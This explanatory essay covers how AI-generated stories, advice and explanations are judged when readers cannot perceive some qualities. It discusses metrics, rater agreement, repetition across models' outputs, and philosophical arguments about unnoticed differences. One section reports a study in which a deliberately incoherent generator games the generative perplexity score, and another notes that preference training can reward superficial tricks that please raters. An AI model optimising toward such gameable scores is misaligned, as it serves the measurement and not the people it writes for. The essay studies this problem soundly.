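# Judging AI-generated text when users cannot perceive its quality

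## What open-ended text is and how people judge it

Open-ended generation means producing text for a request that many different answers could satisfy, with no answer key to check them against. People constantly ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for open-ended text, including stories, advice, reports and explanations. Companies and researchers have to judge the results to compare models and train new ones. They mostly do this by asking people to read the text and say what they think, but these readers often cannot perceive what makes one text better than another.

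Two models asked for a 300-word story about grief could write very different stories that are both good. One might write about a widow who spends a Saturday sorting her husband's coats and never mentions that he has died. The other might write a fable about a village that keeps the voices of its dead in jars. A reader who prefers the first story has not found a mistake in the second. By contrast, the question "What is 17 × 24?" has one correct answer, 408, and anyone with the answer key will give the same verdict, even someone who cannot multiply. A grief story has no answer key, so the verdict depends on what the evaluator is able to notice.

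The difference also matters for training. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a computer can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run a program against tests, without a person inspecting each response. Creative writing and open questions may have several valid outcomes, and any score a developer uses for them is a stand-in for the real goal.

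Open-ended requests are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a second model to classify 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4. It labelled 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. Creative content made up 58% of the open-ended requests, explanations of concepts 23.6%, analytical and interpretive questions 22.6%, and brainstorming 15.2%; a request could have several labels. The category therefore includes much more than literature, and parts of an open-ended answer can still be wrong. For example, an explanation of how vaccines work can contain a false sentence even though there is no single correct way to explain it.

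Any judgement of such a text involves a producer, an evaluator, a user and a standard. The producer, here usually a language model, writes the text. The evaluator judges it, and may be a paid rater, an expert, another model or the person who requested the text. The user is the person the text is for. The standard is what the evaluator should judge by, such as enjoyment, accuracy or originality. When someone asks a chatbot for a bedtime story and enjoys it, they are both user and evaluator, and the standard is their own enjoyment. When a hospital has a model draft advice for patients going home, the user is the patient, the evaluator may be a doctor, and the standard includes medical accuracy, which the patient may be unable to check. Accuracy is then a hidden quality, which is a feature that makes a text better or worse but that a given user cannot perceive when judging it. The main dispute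 is whether a standard may include hidden qualities and, if so, who could apply it.

### Ways of judging

The oldest automatic method compares the text with a reference, which is an example answer written in advance. ROUGE, as *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) defines it, counts the words and word sequences that the two texts share. BERTScore compares their meaning, using numerical representations of the words in context. This can work tolerably well for a summary or a translation. But if the story about the widow were the reference, the fable about the jars would score badly however good it was, because it tells a different story. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) gives this as the reason that comparing text with a reference often suits open-ended work poorly.

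The reference need not be the best answer either. In *HoWToBench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,302 Chinese writing tasks, each with a human-written reference. They asked experts to pick the best text from the reference and three model-written ones. In 137 tasks, the experts chose a model's text over the human one. Feng and colleagues also found that overlap scores were vulnerable to disturbances in the text.

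Other automatic statistics measure a property of the text itself, such as how varied its vocabulary is or how easily a language model can predict it, without comparing it to a reference. They cost almost nothing to run.

On a rating scale, the evaluator gives each text a number, often from 1 to 5. In a pairwise preference, the evaluator reads two texts and says which is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. People tend to agree more on pairs than on ratings because comparing is mentally simpler, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). A reader may be unsure whether the widow's story deserves a 3 or a 4 but still know which of two stories they would rather read. However, preferring one text does not show that either is good. Statisticians can turn many such choices into a ranking, but the assumptions they use need to be examined separately.

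A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a text. For the grief story, the criteria might include whether the story keeps to about 300 words, whether the ending follows from what comes before, and whether the language is free of stock phrases. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) explains that evaluators have long relied on such criteria because word-overlap measures miss qualities including factual consistency, organisation and whether the text does what was requested. A rubric can draw an evaluator's attention to something they would have missed. But someone has to choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts. Feng and colleagues warn that a plain average of the sub-scores may not reflect overall quality, and they set new weights for each request.

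A model judge is a language model used to evaluate text. It can score a text against a rubric or choose between two texts, with or without a reference (*The illusion of a perfect metric*, 2025). It is fast and cheap, but its accuracy varies a good deal with the task. Its verdicts can also be consistent without being sound. The judge used for *Aegix Pulse* was fairly consistent between runs, but the differences it found did not always point in the same direction as those found by human reviewers.

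### How an automatic statistic can fail

Generative perplexity shows what can go wrong when a cheap number stands in for reading. To compute it, a researcher takes a generated text and runs a second language model, the scorer, over it one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). At each step the scorer assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. With L tokens in the text, the statistic is

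exp( −(1/L) × the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities ).

A generative perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, about as hard for the scoring model to predict as a random pick from 20 equally likely tokens. Lower values are considered better, on the assumption that fluent text is easier to predict than garbled text. The statistic is standard in work on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps, whereas most language models write from left to right. Researchers usually test a language model by the probability it assigns to human-written text, but in practice they cannot compute this exactly for diffusion models.

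In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) tried to get good scores with text built to be incoherent. One of their generators, Periodic-400, is untrained. It prints the 400 most common tokens in a large collection of web text, in order of frequency (a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of", "and", "a", "in"), and repeats the list until it reaches 1,024 tokens, so every output is the same. It scored 19.6, second best among sixteen generators. The leader, a trained diffusion model, scored 19.3, and Plaid, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 20.7. Periodic-400 also ranked first for the variety of words within each text, a measure researchers often report as a safeguard against repetitive output.

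Franca and Tong then had four language models compare the texts in pairs. The most decisive, Nvidia's Nemotron, ranked Periodic-400 last. Two others also ranked it below every trained system, but not last. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, named no winner in 93% of comparisons, so it barely separated the generators. Human raters compared only the trained systems and real text, because the word list was obviously incoherent.

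The statistic rewards predictability, and a text can be predictable without being any good. A list that starts again after 400 tokens goes round more than twice in 1,024, so the scorer has probably had an easy time with the later rounds. There is also a fault in what the number adds up. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, analysed the relation between generative perplexity and entropy, which is a measure of variety, and Franca and Tong put the result like this. Write G for the generator and R for the scorer. Then

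L × log(generative perplexity) = H(G) + D(G‖R),

where H(G) is the variety of the generator's outputs and D(G‖R) is how far they lie from what the scorer itself would write. A generator can lower the total by writing more like the scorer or simply by becoming less varied, and the statistic cannot tell these apart. The best possible score goes to a generator that always emits the one sequence the scorer finds most probable.

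Generative perplexity still has some value. Among the twelve trained generators alone, none of which was built to exploit it, its ranking closely matched Nemotron's, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it failed on a system that someone had built to exploit it. This is worrying for any score a developer means to train against, because training is a search for whatever scores well.

### How preferences become training

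Because there is no formula for a good story, developers train language models on people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this technique, known as RLHF, in three steps. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Next, people compare answers to the same request, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives a numerical score to an answer to a given request. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score highly.

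Lambert compares RLHF with a newer method that trains on checkable tasks such as mathematics, and says that preference training is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The reward model learns only from the evaluators' choices. If evaluators regularly overlook a weakness in grief stories, the language model isn't trained to avoid it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF assumes each person has a preference about the answer, the task captures that preference, and pooling people's judgments recovers the truth when they disagree. The first thing to measure is therefore how much people disagree.

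### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often evaluators give the same verdict. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people tossing coins would also agree some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give as

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe),

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement that chance alone would produce.

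Suppose two raters read 100 pairs of stories and pick the same story in 60 of them. Each picks the first story in half the pairs. By chance, they would both pick the first story in 25 pairs and both pick the second in another 25, so they would agree on 50. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2, which means their agreement is a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

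The chance term depends on how often each rater picks each story. If both pick the first story 80% of the time, the chance term is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same 60 agreements give a kappa of −0.25. Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more raters, uses the share of rater pairs that agree on each item.

A kappa of 0.2 shows that the two raters agree little beyond chance, but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. The raters might have identical tastes but be careless. If each independently makes mistakes on about 28 pairs in 100, they will agree on about 60. They might both be perfectly consistent but prefer different stories in 40 of the pairs. Or one might have taken "better" to mean more moving and the other to mean better written.

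In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a set of comparisons after three days, and across 75 comparisons they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. The sample is small, but if we ignore ties and assume slips are random, two people with identical tastes who were this inconsistent would also agree only 68% of the time, a kappa of 0.36. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had rated the same exchange, in which the user writes "Hello" and the model offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions, so there was probably no preference to measure. Inconsistency also doesn't always average out. In one set of ratings of how harmful requests were, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale.

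*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues for recording and analysing differences of taste where a task draws on people's own beliefs and experience. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 verdicts on each pair of answers to open-ended requests, and for some pairs the verdicts were spread almost evenly over all the options. Such datasets commonly have about three raters per item, which would make that spread easy to miss.

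The form of the question can also produce disagreement. In a study for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers dropped one rater who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements among the remaining five, one rater called a tie and another chose an answer. When both raters in a pair chose an answer, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.68. The raters mostly agreed about which answer was better but differed over when a difference was big enough to mention.

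A single agreement figure cannot separate the causes of disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats the error in a single label as the sum of the item's difficulty, the rater's stable tendencies and the rater's momentary lapses. Having the same person judge the same item again helps isolate the lapses. It does not reveal an unclear question, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, because a rater who reads "helpful" as "informative" will read it that way every time. To find that problem, researchers have to ask raters what they took the word to mean.

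High agreement can also occur because raters missed the same flaw. If the ending of the widow's story is copied from a famous novel that neither rater has read, both may prefer that story, and kappa will count their shared oversight as agreement.

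## Ways in which a quality can be hidden from the user

A quality is hidden from a user if that user, reading in the ordinary way, would give the same verdict whether or not the text had it. Reading in the ordinary way means reading one answer, soon after it arrives, with the knowledge and habits the user already has. For example, the originality of the ending of the widow's story is hidden from a reader who does not know the famous novel, because that reader would judge the story the same way whether its author invented the ending or copied it.

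A quality is not hidden in this sense if people respond to it, even if they can't name it. Suppose a researcher writes two versions of the widow's story that differ only in the rhythm of their sentences, and asks 200 readers which they prefer. If rhythm made no difference, about 100 would choose each version, and chance would rarely shift the count by more than 14. If 130 choose the version with the more varied rhythm, the rhythm affected their verdict, even if they all say they chose it because it felt sadder. An even split is harder to interpret, because half the readers might like the varied rhythm and half dislike it. To find out, the researcher would have to give each reader several such pairs and see whether that person's choices were consistent.

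### Five reasons for missing a quality

A user can miss a quality even when everything they need to judge it is on the page. For example, it takes trained attention to notice a stock image, which is a comparison so overused that it no longer adds much, such as a cracked mirror for a failing marriage. To test whether a quality is hidden in this way, a researcher can teach readers what to look for and then give them new stories without hints. The stories have to be new because a confident teacher can talk a reader into disliking almost any sentence.

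Sometimes a quality is hidden because the user lacks the information to judge it. For example, a reader can't tell whether a cited paper exists just by reading closely. An evaluator can test for this by giving the user the missing information, such as by showing them the library catalogue, and asking for their verdict again.

Other qualities show only later. Advice about a sore back reads the same on the first day whether or not it will work. To test it, evaluators need to follow up with users after a few weeks and compare their results with those of people who received different advice, since many sore backs get better anyway.

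Some qualities also belong to a collection of answers, so a user who sees only one answer can't perceive them. For example, a story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias is fine on its own, but it is a problem if a model gives that story to most people who ask for one. Evaluators can detect this by collecting many answers and reading them side by side.

Finally, there may be qualities that no human can perceive, whatever training, information, time or examples they have. People could test for these only indirectly, such as by having a computer check a proof too long for anyone to follow. Nobody could be certain that a quality belonged in this category, because better training or tools might one day let people perceive it.

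The reason a quality is hidden can differ from one user to another. A patient who lacks the information cannot tell that a dose in the hospital's advice is wrong, while a pharmacist may spot the error at once.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify the things people buy in a similar way. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before buying, from experience qualities, which the buyer discovers only afterwards. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* (1974) gives the style of a dress as an example of a search quality and the taste of canned tuna as an example of an experience quality. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, which a buyer may be unable to judge even after using them.

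*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes two ways later economists have used the term "credence good". Under the first, buyers can tell whether a purchase helped but don't know what they needed. For example, a driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. Under the second, buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with tuna sold as dolphin-friendly.

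Both definitions fit some chatbot requests. Someone who asks about a persistent cough doesn't know whether they need reassurance or a chest X-ray. When users ask for a reference, they know they want a real paper but may be unable to tell whether they got one. If they can tell within a week whether advice worked, its quality is more like the taste of the tuna, which a buyer learns by eating it.

A buyer's knowledge can affect what they receive. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Differences in health or in attitudes to surgery could explain some of the gap, but we would expect such a gap if unnecessary operations were harder to sell to well-informed patients.

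The comparison fails in several places, beginning with what the seller knows. In the standard model of a credence good, the seller is an expert who diagnoses what the buyer needs and then decides whether to be honest about it. The usual remedies aim to make honesty profitable. In an experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that making sellers liable for providing sufficient quality had a crucial effect on market efficiency, while letting buyers verify the quality they received had at best a minor one.

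But a company that runs a chatbot usually doesn't know which of its answers contain an invented reference, and it is even less likely to know which of its stories are stale. Liability might lead it to check the references, but it is much less clear how a court would decide that a story about grief wasn't good enough. In the model, a repair either fixes the car or doesn't, and a more expensive repair than the car needed adds nothing, whereas a story has no point at which it is good enough and further quality adds nothing.

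The provider of a paid language-model service knows more than the customer about how many tokens an answer used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the idea of credence goods to these services, where the customer may have to trust the provider's token count. This concerns the bill rather than the quality of the writing.

The economists' scheme also has no obvious place for trained attention. Readers can inspect a stock image before they pay for the story, so it should be a search quality, yet many never notice it. The scheme could be stretched to cover this case by counting the years of reading it takes to notice the image as part of the work of inspection. The image would then be a credence quality for people who haven't done that reading. But this wouldn't explain how attention works or how to test for it.

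Repetition fits Nelson's account of experience goods worst. Nelson argues that the buyer's main power over such goods is to stop buying them, so a company that sells bad tuna loses its customers. This assumes that each tin can be judged by itself. Customers want the tenth tin to taste like the first, but a tenth story may be flawed because it resembles the first nine.

### Stock images and trained attention

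In early 2025, a writer asked a model from DeepSeek for a story that might get into *SmokeLong*, a leading magazine of flash fiction (very short stories). The writer had run a flash fiction review and taught the form to undergraduates. The model wrote about Clara, who finds her shadow coiled under the kitchen table. The shadow takes the shape of someone she buried six months earlier.

The former editor would have been happy enough to see this story in an undergraduate workshop, since it had striking images and a dark theme. But grief is the most basic subject in flash fiction, a shadow is the most basic metaphor for it, and the story seemed to have no deeper meaning.

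For contrast, the editor discussed a story by Allison Field Bell that *SmokeLong* had published. The narrator's girlfriend, who used to be religious, won't hold her hand as they pass a church. Bell writes "god" without a capital, which the editor connected with the narrator's failure to understand what the girlfriend feels. Bell also leaves out the comma a reader might expect in "This is Utah after all", which adds to the stilted, small-town feeling. Someone reading for the plot could miss both details.

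DeepSeek's model wrote a story very similar to the fable about a village that keeps the voices of its dead in jars, so the fable is less inventive than it may have sounded. In the model's story, two people have stored sounds in jars for years, and when the jar of Sam's laughter breaks, the laughter pools on the floorboards like amber. Their collection includes the sigh of a hospital ventilator, and the editor asked how the two could have collected that sound together if one of them was dying on the machine. Any reader can follow this objection once someone raises it, even one who hasn't read much flash fiction. A possible answer is that the ventilator was a parent's.

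Another writer on AI replied in detail to the editor's reading and thought the test was unfair. A person writing for a demanding magazine would study examples, discard several ideas and revise, whereas the model had produced one draft from a short instruction. The magazine had also chosen its stories from hundreds or thousands of submissions. The critic gave GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, several published stories as examples and had it list ideas, choose one and revise the result. Most of the published stories were about death or grief, so the critic saw no reason to fault a machine for that theme.

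The editor found the same faults in the revised story, including lists of vivid but predictable objects and a neat one-line ending. The editor and the critic then argued over a sentence in which mourners trust the narrator's silence, or perhaps the hunger of the earth. The editor thought it meant nothing. The critic replied that the mourners could be trusting a witness to keep their secret and the ground to hide the evidence, and that nobody would have objected if a human had written it. The editor accepted that this made sense of the sentence but still disliked it, having rejected many similar lines by human authors. The editor also admitted to a possible prejudice against machines.

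The two disagreed partly about whether the images were stale and partly about whether stale images make a story bad. A researcher could test the first question by asking several experienced readers to mark the stale images in a mixed set of stories, without telling them who wrote each one, and checking whether they marked the same images. If they did, the researcher could teach some general readers to spot stale images and check whether they marked the same ones as the experienced readers in new stories. The editor was only one reader and knew which stories came from a machine, so the editor's reading can suggest what to look for but can't show that other trained readers would see it too. The editor was also judging models from early 2025, and after later reading scenes by Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, thought it was the first to write pretty good fiction.

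In *Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist analyzes a pattern in fiction by DeepSeek-R1 and by an unreleased OpenAI model trained to write it. Scott Alexander calls this analysis the only good theory of taste and summarizes its central idea in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, on Astral Codex Ten. The models cram their stories with what the poet Allen Ginsberg called "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that grab the reader's attention at once. Many of them pair something abstract with something concrete, such as laughter with a jar or emotions with dyed cloth. Such a phrase can impress a reader the first time and be tiresome by the tenth story.

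Pairing a feeling with a household object takes little effort, because almost any combination works and a willing reader will supply a connection. Someone who first reads about laughter in a jar may reasonably assume that the writer chose the jar for a reason, but they may stop looking for a reason after they also read about grief in a drawer and regret in a teapot.

Whether an image is stock depends partly on how often it appears in other texts. An experienced editor remembers thousands of stories, and can notice in a single one what a newcomer would notice only after reading many.

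### Sameness across answers

Most users have no such collection in their heads, and asking more of them to rate single answers won't make up for it. Suppose a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, and evaluators who read that answer alone rate it qᵢ. Then

average rating = the sum of pᵢ × qᵢ

chance that two answers are the same = the sum of pᵢ².

If evaluators would rate each of twenty different stories 4 out of 5, a model that always writes the first story gets the same average rating as a model that picks evenly among all twenty. The chance that two outputs are the same story is 1 for the first model and 1 in 20 for the second. Collecting more ratings would not reveal this difference, because it would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

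Users also rarely compare their answers with each other's. If 1,000 people each ask for a metaphor about time and 800 of them get a river, each of the 800 has received a reasonable metaphor. *Generative AI mode collapse* calls this loss of variety "mode collapse" and argues that it persists because training on preferences often greatly improves the answer a user sees by default. The loss is visible only across many outputs, so a casual user will miss it.

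Jiang and colleagues assembled such a body of outputs by collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used a separate model to turn every answer into a vector, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. For two vectors a and b, the similarity is

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models from Alibaba's Qwen family gave the same one, word for word.

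It is hard to know how alarming a similarity of 0.8 is without a comparison. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen would differ whoever wrote them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter comparison, using answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 roughly two to three times as often, so answering the same request explains much of their similarity, but not all of it.

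In a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of these answers, and in 90.2% of the answers in the data they obtained from Jiang and colleagues, which covered 43 models. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, rivers and weavers, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of their data. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so other requests are likely to produce less extreme figures.

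Even at 90%, the models may be no less varied than people, because the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time and a thousand people asked the same question might mostly choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of them, so they did not use the answers as a comparison.

Someone comparing one model's story with one person's could easily miss that models' stories are less varied as a group. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) used stories and prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to one another's ideas. They measured how similar the narratives were using human judgements and three automatic methods. Stories from ten models were consistently more like one another than the human stories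 were. The most advanced models tended towards a generic story that was close to individual human stories, but their stories together lacked the variety of the human collection.

The human collection has many authors, and a single author asked for fifty stories would probably repeat themselves too. The comparison is therefore a little unfair as a test of whether a model is more repetitive than a person, but it is about right as a test of what happens when many people get their stories from a few models instead of from one another.

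*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) identifies words that recur across AI-generated stories. Of 20,000 stories generated with four models from different developers, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words, which included characters' names, places and professions. Contemporary English literature uses these words far less. They were also rare in the later-stage training data of OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes such data. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that data, about 4%, contained any of them, which suggests that the models didn't simply pick up the repetition from training stories. The researchers suspect that training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content plays a part, but they haven't tested this.

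Plots and verse forms also recur. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarises work by Xu and colleagues, who found that plot elements recurred across model-written stories, while human plots were rarely recreated. It also describes a comparison of 5,760 poems by GPT models with 3,874 by humans, in which the models relied heavily on rhyme, four-line stanzas and the pronoun "we". In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), popular Chinese models continued the openings of novels, repeatedly producing a hero who sets out, conquers an enemy and triumphs. That outline is broad enough to fit much human adventure fiction, so it is weaker evidence than the recurring names.

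*Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved people's individual stories but made the stories less varied as a group. An evaluator who read only one of those stories would see the improvement but not the loss of variety.

Rewording the request may make a model's answers more varied, though the evidence is mixed. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the labelling model could classify. However, the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't measure whether the new metaphors were any good. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that stories became little more varied when they told models what to avoid or raised the temperature, a setting that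 makes word choice more random. The results may differ because a one-line metaphor is easier to change than a whole plot.

A user can sometimes notice the repetition without collecting thousands of stories. Someone who knows how often Elias and his lighthouse turn up may recognise them in the next story they read.

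## Does a difference count if the user cannot notice it?

Suppose someone reads the widow's story on a train and never comes across the novel from which its author copied the ending. The reader enjoys the story and has forgotten it by the next day. It is tempting to say that the copying made no difference to that reader. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The purpose of a text is to serve its user.
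2. A text can serve its user only through what the user experiences.
3. A difference the user cannot notice does not change what the user experiences.

It follows that a difference the user cannot notice cannot make the text better or worse for that user. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

Philosophers have held views much like the two premises about experience. Henry Sidgwick thought that nothing improved a life unless it entered consciousness, a view that *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* calls the "experience requirement". *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination* describes a similar view about art, that a feature matters aesthetically only if it affects how people experience the work, and that it can do so only if they can tell works with the feature from works without it.

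The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked whether two pictures can differ aesthetically for a viewer who can't tell them apart now, and whether they can differ if nobody will ever be able to tell them apart. The argument about users concerns one person at one time, so it is meant to hold even if an expert would see the difference immediately.

### Testing the premises

People can notice the effects of a feature without noticing the feature. Patients might think two versions of a hospital leaflet equally good, although one puts the warning signs at the top and the other puts them on the back. A month later, a patient who took home the first version could recognise an infection because of it and phone the hospital. A defender of the argument can reply that the leaflet did change the patient's experience, only later. This reply works, but the argument then no longer supports judging leaflets by what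 patients think on the day they read them.

People can also experience two things differently when they can't tell them apart. *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination* borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which a society makes no paintings but makes "guernicas". These have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but stick out from the wall like relief maps. To members of that society, Picasso's picture would be a perfectly flat guernica. It looks violent to us, but Walton thought it might look cold and lifeless to them. Someone who knew both traditions could therefore experience two identical objects differently if they took one for a painting and the other for a guernica.

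In the same way, a reader who knows that the ending is copied may experience the same words differently. But we don't always learn something about a work when our experience of it changes. A comedian can make an audience hear silly English sentences in an Italian aria without teaching them anything about the aria. And the reader on the train doesn't know about the copying, so Walton's example doesn't show that the copying affected that reader.

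The premise that a text serves its user only through experience has a different problem, which is that people often want something besides an experience. Someone with a persistent cough wants treatment for the disease they have, and a reassuring explanation of the wrong disease doesn't give them that. Such a mistake usually affects the patient's experience eventually, because the cough gets worse, so a proper test of the premise needs a mistake whose effects the user never notices.

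Suppose a woman gives a chatbot some old family letters and asks which village her great-grandmother came from. It names the wrong village. She travels there, is deeply moved, and never finds out. The right answer might have given her an equally good trip, but she wanted to see her great-grandmother's village and she didn't.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known case of this kind. *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (Hawkins, 2016) examines what it proves. The machine can make people feel that they are writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank they have forgotten about. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, even though the machine would offer them the best life available if experience were all that mattered to well-being. Other philosophers use more ordinary cases, such as a person who is happy with a partner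 and doesn't know that the partner is unfaithful.

Hawkins points out that nobody had rigorously tested how most people would answer Nozick's question. People might also refuse for reasons unrelated to their own good. They might want to know what happens to the people they love, whether or not knowing would benefit them. A defender of the premise could likewise argue that, in the case of the woman and the village, the truth would have satisfied her curiosity without making her life any better.

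That reply is reasonable for well-being but less convincing for texts. She asked a question and got a false answer, so the text failed to do what she wanted, even if a true answer would not have improved her life. The premise is plausible only if "serving" a user means giving them good experiences, but people ask for many texts for other reasons.

Users may learn to notice differences they now miss. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the example of the forger Han van Meegeren, whose paintings leading experts accepted as Vermeers in the 1930s. Today an informed amateur can easily tell the two painters apart, because people know who painted which pictures and can compare them. Goodman therefore argued that knowing a picture is a forgery matters even to a viewer who can't yet see the difference, since it is evidence of a difference the viewer "can learn to perceive".

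Allesøe (2018), in *Goodman and Cavell on fakes*, objects that Goodman hasn't explained why a difference that someone could learn to see is aesthetic. The objection also applies to writing. Someone could learn to tell two models' stories apart by their semicolons, but that difference wouldn't make either model's stories better. Such a difference counts against a story only if seeing it would change what the reader gets from the story, as it does when a reader grows tired of an image.

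Finally, a text often affects people other than the user. Suppose sixty people apply for the same job, and each asks a model for a covering letter. All sixty like their letters, but the employer finds that every letter opens with the same childhood memory. The repetition hurts the applicants' chances, although none of them could have noticed it from their own letter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the harm falls on outsiders. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories. Counting their answers might fairly measure their immediate enjoyment, but it leaves out the copyright holders.

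How much these objections matter depends on why the quality is hidden.

| Why the quality is hidden | Main objection to ignoring it | Where the argument survives |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing it takes trained attention | Readers may tire of easy effects as they read more | Someone who rarely reads that kind of text |
| The user lacks information | The user may want the thing itself, such as the right village | Facts the user doesn't care about |
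| It shows only later | The user will experience the result | Almost nowhere |
| It belongs to a collection of answers | Repetition grows tiresome and can affect other people | One story, read once and shared with nobody |
| No human can perceive it | It may still serve a purpose, such as making a proof valid | Beauty that nobody could ever perceive |

The argument is strongest for pure entertainment, where someone reads a story once for pleasure, doesn't rely on anything in it and doesn't pass it on. Even a copied ending may not matter in that case. In *Contra Everyone On Taste*, Scott Alexander asks us to imagine being awed by a Renaissance-style sculpture, then learning from a placard that someone from Ohio mass-produced it around 1995. He doubts that this discovery could make the awe a mistake. He compares caring about where a moving work came from to choosing a medicine because there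 is a good story about its invention.

However, a work of art may have several purposes, while a medicine has one main purpose. People seem to value originality in art, although nobody can see it just by looking. A reader who wants a writer with new ideas has much more reason to mind the copied ending than the reader on the train, who only wanted to pass an hour.

### Alexander's featureless sphere

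Alexander's May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten challenges the authority of experts over everyone else's taste. It generalizes nostalgebraist's account of AI fiction into a theory that bad taste is the overuse of effects that are easy to produce and impress an untrained audience, but irritate people who have seen them too often.

Alexander thinks this explains the AI fiction. A small model under strong pressure to please raters with little training will learn a few superficial tricks and use them constantly. Alexander sees something similar in a Kenyan writer's account of school English exams. Teachers taught pupils to open with a proverb and to write "strode purposefully" instead of "walked", because examiners rewarded both.

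Small children are even easier to please. Alexander's daughter loves "Choo Choo Train", a relentlessly cheerful song with train whistles, and both of Alexander's twins love orange juice, which gets most of its calories from sugar. Posters for children combine rainbows, sparkles and smiling animals, all of which are easy to draw. Good taste means leaving out such effects so that people can pay attention to subtler patterns that only a master could get right.

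Alexander accepts that there is some truth in this. In poetry, the art Alexander knows best, clichés and stock images stand out. But Alexander also likes buildings with bright colours, symmetry and statues of dragons on the roof, hasn't yet seen enough of them to be annoyed, and doesn't consider this a character flaw. If critics banned all the easy effects and then all the moderately difficult ones, perhaps only ten geniuses could make good art and only ten connoisseurs could enjoy it, while everyone else would have to live among things they found ugly.

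Alexander then imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that finds even our most sophisticated art too easy to make to be worth admiring. In five minutes it produces a million designs for the kind of house that architects praise for reimagining what a house is. The only art it finds difficult enough to admire looks to us like a featureless sphere, because we can't perceive the changes in its surface texture. Alexander asks whether we would have to give up the greatest human art and appreciate only featureless spheres, and if not, why we should care when a human expert makes the same argument about the art that ordinary people like.

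A superintelligence would perceive things that an expert can't and be bored by things the expert loves. The same is true of an expert compared with a general reader. If finer perception were enough to give a judge authority over everyone else's taste, we would all have to defer to the superintelligence. Unless we accept that, the expert needs to give us some other reason to follow their judgment.

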